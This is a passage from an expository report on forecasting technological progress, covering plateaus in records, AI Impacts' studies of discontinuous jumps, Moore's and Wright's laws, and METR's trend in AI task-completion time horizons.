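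More powerful pulses were by then damaging the lasers' own components. In 1985 physicists found a way to avoid this by stretching a pulse before amplifying it and compressing it afterwards. Heninger's chart shows no new record until 1995, although gaps in the data may account for some of the delay. By the end of the series, the best lasers were about 16 orders of magnitude more intense than an argon flash, even though the record had been flat for more than half of the years since 1943.

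Growth has been slower since. *Power record falls as laser emits 300 TW* (2008) reported that an American laser reached 2 × 10²² watts per square centimetre in 2008. A Korean team later passed 10²³, which *Ti:Sapphire Laser Breaks Record for Pulse Intensity* describes as about ten times a result from 2004. Optics and Photonics News' *Intensity Hike Might Bust the Vacuum* reports that in 2026 a group led by British physicists showed that more precisely shaped pulses should allow intensity to be raised by many orders of magnitude. If the method works at full power, lasers may be near the end of another slow period.

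### The chance that a plateau ends

An average length of 21 years suggests that a plateau has a 1/21 chance of ending each year. If that rate is constant, the chance that it ends within ten years is

1 − (20/21)^10 ≈ 39%

This is somewhat too high, because at least three of the plateaus were still going when the data ended. Tractors and steam plants were still flat in 1970, where Sahal's figures stop, and nobody had beaten Apollo 13's record when Heninger wrote. These unfinished plateaus add years of waiting but no endings. Counting them that way gives fifteen endings in 376 years, which is a rate of about 1/25 per year and a ten-year chance of 33%. Artemis II adds a sixteenth ending and three more years, which raises the chance to 35%.

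The lengths also allow a rough test of whether the rate really is constant.

| Plateaus that had already lasted | Number | Ended within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 12 | 5 |
| More than 20 years | 7 | 3 |
| More than 30 years | 3 | 0 |

The chance is about 40% in both of the first two rows. If plateaus followed the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again, the chance would fall from one half after ten years to one third after twenty. There are too few cases to rule that out, but they give no sign that a twenty-year plateau is harder to end than a ten-year one. Two of the three plateaus in the last row, those for bridges and tall structures, ended in their fifth decade.

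The data include no plateaus shorter than five years. A record that has not moved for two years is usually between improvements, and including such pauses would make the average plateau much shorter and the chance of an early end much higher. This matters to someone who has just noticed that a record is flat. For plateaus that have already lasted more than five years, the ten-year chance of an end is 32%, almost the same as before.

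The choice of series is a more serious problem. Eight of the eleven come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which picked trends that looked likely to contain large jumps. A record that has just jumped is often hard to beat. In 1963, for example, a television mast in North Dakota sharply raised the height record, which then hardly moved for 46 years. Plateaus make up 46% of the years in these eight series and 37% in Sahal's three. But Sahal's series measure the average machine in use, which changes more gradually than a record, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from selection.

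The 18 plateaus are also not independent. Nine of the series have data for 1944, and six of them were flat that year. Some of those plateaus may be unrelated to the war, but a forecaster who treats them as six separate pieces of evidence will be too confident.

People are also more likely to notice long plateaus than short ones, because there are more years in which to notice them. The average plateau lasted 21 years, but a year picked at random from the 376 belongs, on average, to a plateau of 31 years. Someone who reads that a technology has stalled and looks up its history should therefore expect a plateau longer than the 21-year average.

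A 30% to 40% chance per decade is a reasonable starting point for an established plateau when the forecaster knows nothing else about it. Forecasters usually know something about the plateau's cause, which can justify a very different figure.

### Why progress stops and what restarts it

AI Impacts lists several possible causes, beginning with physical limits. A steam plant, for instance, cannot turn all of its heat into work. The largest share it can convert, known as the Carnot limit, is

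1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot

where the temperatures, in kelvins, are those at which heat leaves and enters the engine. With steam at 823 K (550°C) and cooling at 303 K (30°C), the limit is 63%. Better turbines can bring a plant closer to 63% but never past it. If a record is already near such a limit, the average length of past plateaus is irrelevant, because this one may never end.

However, a supposed limit can be wrong. Until 1986, the leading theory of superconductivity appeared to rule it out above about 30 K. Ceramic superconductors exceeded that limit that year and reached about three times that temperature the next. Other limits are real but apply to only one kind of device, such as light sources that glow because they are hot. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a limit holds for every possible design or only for the designs in use.

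Sahal's idea of a "technological guidepost" describes this second situation. A guidepost is a basic design whose few essential features stay the same while engineers make many improvements. Progress stops once they have the best possible version and starts again when a new basic design appears. Wheel-driven cars gave way to jet-powered cars this way, and argon flashes gave way to lasers.

A successor design often exists for years before it sets the record, so forecasters can look for one even though the theory does not predict when it will come. Germany's V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometres without a crew in 1942, nine years before rocket aircraft took the human altitude record. Jet aircraft first flew in 1939, and jet cars took the land speed record 24 years later. The chance that a plateau ends is probably higher than the base rate if a promising successor already works elsewhere, and probably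 lower if nobody has even proposed one.

The two records broken in 2026 fit the theory less well. Artemis II used a large rocket and a capsule, as Apollo had, and the superconductor was a material from 1993. Sahal could have called the sudden release of pressure a new guidepost, but if any change that restarts progress counts as one, the theory is true by definition and predicts nothing.

Sometimes a record stalls because nobody wants to pay for a better one. Heninger suggests that farmers have less reason to want efficient tractors when fuel becomes cheaper. The altitude record after 1970 is a clearer example, and the land speed record may be another, since a supersonic car has no obvious customers. Such plateaus end when someone has a reason to fund a new attempt, and the plans are often public well in advance. In 2020, NASA's budget and launch schedule were a better guide to when the altitude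 record would be broken than the average length of past plateaus.

A technology can also reach the limits of the system around it. A railway gains little from a stronger locomotive if its couplings and sidings cannot handle longer trains. Progress then depends on investment in the rest of the railway, which may take decades.

When a war or another emergency diverts researchers, the plateau has a natural end, though the altitude record shows that recovery can take years. Regulation can hold back a technology for as long as the rule lasts. In 1973, for example, the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land, which removed much of the market for faster airliners. When that kind of plateau ends depends on politics, so engineering records are of little help in predicting it.

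A plateau can also prolong itself. Governments moved money away from superconductivity during the decades when the record at ordinary pressure did not rise, which left fewer people to break it. After the discoveries of 1986, by contrast, physicists crowded into a marathon session of about 50 talks in 1987 that became known as "the Woodstock of physics", as Physics Today's *The quest for room temperature superconductivity in hydrides* recounts. The yearly chance of a breakthrough therefore depends partly on how recent the last one was, which a constant hazard rate leaves out.

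### Stalled measures in moving fields

During the 33 years when the superconducting record at ordinary pressure did not change, physicists discovered new families of superconductors, including compounds based on iron and nickel. They also made progress under high pressure, where the 1993 ceramic reached 164 K in 1994. After a long pause, hydrogen-rich compounds far exceeded that temperature, and one made with lanthanum reached as much as 260 K in 2019.

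In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) then achieved superconductivity at 25°C in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. They attribute the earlier decades of slow progress to not knowing which compounds to make. The breakthrough came from computer programs that predict which crystal structures are stable. For example, theorists proposed one hydrogen compound in 2012, and experimenters confirmed it a decade later.

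But the record at 298 K required about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure, at which no power cable can operate. Someone who judged the field by its record at ordinary pressure would have missed most of what physicists learned in those decades, but would have been right that practical room-temperature superconductors were still far away. Pickett and colleagues argue that no physical law rules out such superconductors, according to UC Davis's description of their 2026 research plan.

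For computer processors, the measure that stalled turned out to matter much less. That measure is clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at about 740,000 steps per second, and its fastest chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, roughly 5,000 times as many. Twenty years later, the company's fastest desktop chip peaked at 6.2 billion, an increase of about 60%, so the plateau has continued despite a slight rise.

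The cause was heat. The power a chip consumes rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors worked at a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the speed without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip to work in parallel.

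Total computing power therefore continued to grow. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates that computing resources have doubled roughly every two years over the long run, or about a thousandfold in two decades. Programs that must run one step after another gained much less from this growth than programs that can divide their work. A forecaster who used clock speed as the measure of computing in 2004 would have badly underestimated what computers could later do, even if the clock speed forecast was correct.

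Putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000, with no clear downward trend. By 2018, the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 came to about $2,700 per kilogram. Rockets had improved in other ways during the plateau, but their buyers were mostly governments that cared more about reliability than price. The physics of reaching orbit did not change, so lack of competition and weak demand for cheap launches are more likely causes of the plateau than any physical limit.

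In fusion research, whether the plateau has ended depends on the type of machine. A common measure of progress is the ratio of fusion energy released to energy used to heat the fuel. In 1997 the Joint European Torus in England, which confined its fuel with magnets, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a ratio of 0.67. It closed in 2023 without beating that ratio. But in December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses its fuel with lasers, released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a ratio of about 1.5. Its ratio has since exceeded 4. By this measure alone, a 25-year plateau is over, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid in the 2022 experiment.

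## Sudden jumps in technology records

Some plateaus end in a small gain, as with Artemis II, and others in an enormous one, as with the laser. Forecasters who extend trend lines need to know how often records jump, because a jump can bring a result decades ahead of the trend. AI Impacts began collecting examples of such jumps in 2015 to help judge whether AI progress might include one on the way to human-level ability.

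### Measuring a jump in years

Measuring jumps in years of progress lets the group compare bridges with bombs. A worked example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with a record of 600 units that has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years:

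(gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

Because of the subtraction, a rise that ends a plateau does not always count as a jump. If a record stalls for a century and then rises to where the old trend would have taken it, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. A jump is also "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Researchers also use judgement to choose the shape of the earlier trend, which is almost always a straight line or an exponential curve.

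The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt shows how much the shape can matter. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the tallest structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over about 7,000 years, and then this pyramid reached 62.5 metres around 2650 BC. The following calculation is new. On a straight line, structures had been gaining 8 metres every 7,000 years, so a gain of 49.5 metres represents

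49.5 ÷ (8/7,000) ≈ 43,000 years

On an exponential curve, height had been multiplying by 2.6 every 7,000 years, and the pyramid multiplied it by 4.8:

7,000 × ln(62.5/13) ÷ ln(13/5) ≈ 11,500 years

Subtracting the 1,350 or so years since the previous record barely changes either figure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the jump at about 9,000 years, using an exponential curve and a slightly shorter early period. The early heights are also doubtful. Grace notes that the 13-metre structure, a Mesopotamian ziggurat, supported a temple that looks about equally tall. If the total height was 26 metres, the exponential figure drops from 11,500 years to about 3,700.

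The pyramid is a large jump on any of these assumptions, but whether the *Great Eastern* is one depends on the assumed trend. This British steamship of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on Royal Navy warships. However, the warships' growth had been speeding up and fits a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Grace points out that it could hardly have been further ahead, since the curve reaches infinite size in the late 1860s.

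### The ten largest clear cases

Ten events produced a jump that AI Impacts judged both large and robust.

| Event | Record | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 9,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
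| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of any man-made object | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | about 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
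| Yttrium-based ceramic, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but ships held the transatlantic speed record until 1919 because no aeroplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. A modified bomber managed it that year, about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose all at once after sixteen years of gains in aeroplane speed. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, more than twenty times the speed of the fastest aircraft crossing up to 1945. Grace argues that someone who tracked rockets separately from aircraft could have predicted this jump.

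Other jumps happened because someone was willing to pay for an extreme design. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 40 kilometres into the air, but the shells were small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Germany wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

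Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. They depended on newly discovered physics, a critical mass of material to work at all, and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Jumps often mark the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of improvement changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. The record superconducting temperature, for example, rose by 0.41 K a year before the 1987 ceramic superconductor and by 5.7 K a year afterwards. The faster progress can be brief. Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century of Djoser's pyramid, but nobody beat that record for nearly four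 thousand years.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends (53%) contained at least one substantial jump, 15 (39%) contained a large one, and 12 (32%) contained one that was both large and robust. The trends contained 88 jumps from 63 events, since one event can appear in several trends.

These percentages come from a search for jumps, so they are not the base rate for technology in general. The researchers asked the public for examples, offered a bounty and searched the web for graphs with abrupt rises. From about ninety suggestions, they studied those that looked promising and had usable data. This selection favoured trends with jumps, so AI Impacts describes its figures as a "loose upper bound". The bound is loose partly because the researchers covered only a short period for some trends and may have missed jumps outside it.

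The rate also depends on the unit of counting, because several of the trends are closely related, such as the three for speed across the Atlantic. Nine of the 21 areas (43%) had a large, robust jump, compared with 32% of the trends.

A yearly rate is more useful for dating a breakthrough than a share of trends. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in the average trend, which would give a chance of about 1% per decade. That average includes many ancient centuries with little progress and poor records, whereas nine of the ten events in the table happened between 1858 and 1987, so a modern forecaster should probably use a higher rate.

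Jumps account for much more of the progress than their rarity suggests. On average, large, robust jumps produced 14% of the improvement in a trend. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 38%. If AGI corresponds to some unknown level on a measure of ability, the share of progress that comes from jumps is a better guide than their yearly rate to whether a jump will carry AI past that level.

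Evidence from outside AI Impacts also suggests that technologies often improve in steps. *Predicting the path of technological innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) modelled 25 technologies in six markets as a series of steps separated by waits. Technologies with long average waits continued to have large steps. Having more competitors was associated with smaller steps and longer waits. Many of these steps would be too small to count as discontinuities, so the study is stronger evidence for uneven progress than for leaps equal to a century of normal progress.

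### A broader sample

In *Added techprior database* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies, ranging from radar to roller coasters, from Wikipedia's histories of technology, whose editors presumably did not have jumps in mind. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample). This approach covers technologies without good numerical records, but it relies on the impressions of one person, who suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

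To compare his result with AI Impacts' 32%, he assumed that only about a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for large, robust jumps. That leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

In the online comments, a researcher from AI Impacts questioned the one-third figure. Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with areas the group had studied, and seven of those were on his list of big jumps. The group had found a large, robust jump in three of the seven (43%), which suggests that a third is too low. But many of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover dozens of narrower technologies. A broad field has more chances to contain a jump, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

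Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to settle the matter. If the true rate were 32%, three jumps in eight would be about as likely as two. He also split his own list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad fields. The dispute over the one-third figure makes little difference to the estimate. Using 43% instead would give about five technologies out of his 12 big jumps, raising the estimate from 8% to 10%.

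Sempere's judgements about individual technologies matter more. He counted the transistor as a sudden jump because a 1959 design later made integrated circuits possible. Commenters objected that this design was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals, and that the cost of computation fell at much the same rate before and after it. Sempere also thought AI Impacts' test for robustness was too strict. For instance, it excludes the fall in book prices after the printing press because the earlier price records are too unclear.

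Another commenter accepted a 24% chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history, but put the chance of one just as AI reaches human level at 5% or less. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump, and such jumps account for 38% of the progress in those technologies, then about 3% of all progress comes from them. That is also the chance of a jump at human level, assuming that human-level ability is equally likely to fall anywhere along the record. The calculation also assumes that the 38% from AI Impacts' sample holds for Sempere's. Without the correction for selection, the chance would be 14%, which is AI Impacts' figure.

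Sempere gave a higher estimate for AI, about a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point. If AI is the kind of technology that has such a jump, he put the chance at about 2% a year. He admitted he had not reached these numbers in a principled way.

### What tends to happen around a major advance

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa (2022) described four patterns he noticed while working on the AI Impacts study. They concern major new capabilities, such as flight and the laser, and exclude records that were broken mainly because someone wanted a bigger ship or tower.

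He found that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took most of a day to send a short message and failed within weeks. The first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. An inventor who wants to be first usually sacrifices everything else to the one feature that matters. The atomic bomb is the clearest exception, because scarce material and wartime urgency forced its designers to solve the practical problems before their first test.

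Improvement tends to speed up after a sudden jump. The performance of long-distance communications doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years afterwards. Korzekwa suggests this happens because a new device has many easy improvements left to make, and because people learn faster once they have one to work with. He gives computer hardware as a counterexample, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes in the underlying technology.

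Major advances also tend to follow smaller, less famous ones, which often end a long period of slow progress. For example, the argon flash preceded the laser. Before penicillin, doctors had a syphilis treatment so much better than the older ones that people called it the "magic bullet". These earlier gains often shrank or eliminated the jump that AI Impacts had expected to find. Korzekwa considers this pattern weaker than the tendency for progress to be faster after a major advance. Technology as a whole sped up between 1700 and 1950, so almost any invention from that period would have followed unusually rapid progress.

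Finally, experts usually disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb to fail completely, and few of the researchers trying to build the first laser expected the winning design to work. If this holds for AI, disagreement among researchers about how to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far away.

Korzekwa did not test the patterns statistically, and most of his examples began as candidates for sudden jumps. He put the chance that at least one pattern is mostly wrong at about 50%. If the four patterns are independent and equally reliable, that implies about 84% confidence in each. He also thought AI was unlikely to follow the typical course exactly. If it did, an important new capability would first appear in a poor system and then improve very quickly, so a forecaster would have less warning than the weakness of the first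 system suggests.

### AGI and the choice of measure

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) finds no compelling argument for putting the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". The group left the question open because many people who have studied it disagree. It called the base rate "extremely low" early in its research, when it had verified only about five jumps that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. By 2020, Katja Grace of AI Impacts had concluded that large jumps were more common than she used to think, though still not very common.

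One argument for a jump in AI progress is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes despite a short evolutionary separation. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the sudden gain in those abilities is weak evidence about a research field that aims at them directly. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to improve abruptly, finds this reply hard to follow and asks for the missing steps between what evolution was selecting for and the conclusion that the speed of the change isn't evidence. The reply does need those steps, because AI developers also train systems on one task and find that they have improved at others.

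People also disagree about whether the record of other technologies matters at all. In an online discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind started from a chance of about 5%, assuming that perhaps one technology in twenty has had a sudden, important effect. He saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that figure. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, compared the problem to predicting in 1800 how powerful a bomb based on unknown physics would be. He argued that the history of boat and building sizes is "a negligible input" to that question. Shah agreed that reference classes become less useful when new physics is involved, but doubted that AGI differs from existing AI in any comparable way.

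People who accept the base rate still have to choose what to measure. The 300-metre Eiffel Tower was a jump of either 54 years or about 10,000 years, depending on which height record is used. Among structures still standing, the record had risen from 147 to 169 metres in the previous ten years. At that rate, another 131 metres would have taken 59 years, and only five had passed since the last record, which leaves a jump of 54 years. Among the tallest structures ever built, the average gain since 10,000 BC was only 1.4 centimetres a year, because medieval builders had already reached 160 metres before their spires fell. AI Impacts judged only the 54-year jump to be robust.

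Jumps are more common in measures further from what people want. The study's 16 measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six measures that came close to a product's main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, had a large jump. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per kilogram but not clearly in destruction per dollar. The first Atlantic telegraph was so slow that messages longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

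AI Impacts offers an economic explanation for this. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money rose only gradually. The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is, because manufacturers wouldn't know to spend more to reach it.

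The two AI records in the study, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, contained no jump of even ten years. The image data covered only two years before the advance being assessed, and neither record measures general ability. Readers discussing Sempere's estimate disagreed about GPT-3 for a similar reason. Some thought it continued the existing trend in predicting text, while another pointed out that an ability such as writing code could still have jumped.

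Even a smooth trend in a well-chosen measure would not settle when a breakthrough will come. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that the hard part is knowing which point on the trend line corresponds to important events in the world. Someone could correctly predict an AI system's score two years ahead and still not know whether a system with that score could run a laboratory.

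## Steady rates of improvement, in other technologies and in AI

A forecaster who has good data on a technology's past performance can leave breakthroughs out of the calculation. They measure how fast performance has been improving, assume that the rate will hold, and calculate the year when performance will reach the level they care about. Every year's measurement helps to estimate the rate, whereas a twenty-year plateau counts as only one case in a table of plateaus.

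### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly, for any technology that improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write it for costs as

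*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × e^(*μt*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the cost after *t* years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If *μ* is −0.10, a device that costs $100 today costs about $90 next year and $37 in ten years.

Wright's law predicts improvement from cumulative production rather than from time. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage whenever total production to date doubled. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the 200th aeroplane costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much.

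The two laws give the same forecast if production grows steadily. If total production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years, so a 20% cost reduction per doubling works out to about 7% a year. The forecasts diverge when the growth rate changes. If production starts growing by 50% a year, Wright's law implies that costs will fall by 12% a year, while Moore's law still implies 7%.

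*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond et al., 2017) tested Wright's law and Moore's law on past records, using five yearly changes at a time to forecast the years that followed. Wright's law did only slightly better, and in the vast majority of cases both forecasts missed in the same direction by a similar amount. An earlier comparison, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), also ranked Wright's law first, with Moore's law close behind.

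Most trend forecasts for AI use calendar time, as Moore's law does, partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of the number of aeroplanes built. Davidson's versions that count researcher-years or computation are closer to Wright's law. The choice would matter most if investment in AI suddenly slowed, because a forecast based on calendar time would not account for the slowdown.

### How quickly a forecast goes wrong

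Costs don't fall by exactly the same percentage every year, so Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is the drift *μ* plus a random shock. Earlier researchers typically fitted a straight line to the logarithms and treated any departure from it as temporary.

Suppose a technology usually gets 10% cheaper each year and then gets 30% cheaper in a single year. Under the straight-line model, improvement should be slower than usual over the next few years, because the cost will return to the line. Under a random walk, the extra gain is permanent, and the forecast starts from the new, lower cost.

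A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes estimates the drift by taking their average. Two errors then enter a forecast for *τ* years ahead. The shocks of the coming years add up, contributing *σ*²*τ* to the expected squared error, where *σ* is the typical size of one shock. The estimated drift is also a little wrong, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes *σ*²*τ*²/*m*. Together they come to

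*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

More data reduces only the second term, which is the larger one when the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The forecaster also has to estimate *σ* from the same *m* changes. Measured in units of that estimate, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.12 for twenty.

The table shows new calculations with the formula for a technology whose yearly shocks are typically 15%. For simplicity, they assume that the forecaster knows the shocks' typical size in advance. An entry of 2.3 means that the true cost is typically within a factor of 2.3 of the forecast.

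| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 2.6 times |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including computer memory, chemicals and solar panels. They used part of each record to forecast the rest and compared their errors with those the formula predicted. In real records, good years tend to follow good years, which makes the errors larger. They also derived a version that allows for this, and with that change, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

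The same error in forecasting cost can mean very different errors in the date, depending on how fast the technology improves. If it improves by 10% a year, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about eight years of progress. If it doubles every seven months, as one measure of AI long did, the same error equals only about eight months. Dates are therefore easier to forecast from fast trends, provided that the rate doesn't change.

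Long cost records exist mainly for products that stayed on the market, so these 53 technologies may have had steadier progress than most. The formula also assumes that all shocks are of a similar size, so it does not allow for a jump like the atomic bomb.

### The length of task that an AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI is the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the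 curve crosses 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success on two-hour tasks is even on average but varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks it attempted that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer.

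Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 50 minutes. Growth then seemed to speed up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

METR (2026) revised its test that January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used a newer and harder set of tasks and reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The last column of the table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

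| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 report | November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

The doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks. For models since 2023, changing the tasks in January shortened it by a fifth on its own. The new tasks reduced the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them. The November doubling time is much shorter than the original seven months but longer than the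 89 days METR had already measured in January for models since 2024, so it doesn't show that growth sped up again during 2026.

### Seven hours or twenty-seven

A forecaster in March 2025 could have taken the horizon as one hour and extended the seven-month trend. Over the 20 months to November 2026 that gives

2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 135 days, Greenblatt's figure for 2025, it would have reached about 23 hours, so a forecaster who used the recent rate would have come much closer than one who used the long-run rate.

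The two ends of this comparison were measured on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the new tasks would have to inflate the horizon almost fourfold to explain all of it, and the largest increase for any model in the January revision was 55%. The older tasks had also shown fast growth before METR replaced them. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new Claude model had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The seven-month trend would have given three hours. The interval around the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks.

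Long tasks are also hard to time. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. As fewer tasks remained hard for the models, the results also became more sensitive to how METR analyzed them. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

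An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much these problems matter by allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that is the same at both ends of a trend cancels out of the growth rate. It may not cancel between two sets of tasks, but dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves about 12 hours. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time.

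Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. An AI can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the older trend probably overstates how quickly their ability was growing. All the growth since March 2025 has been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive than the doubling times suggest.

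All these horizons come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Other measures of speed

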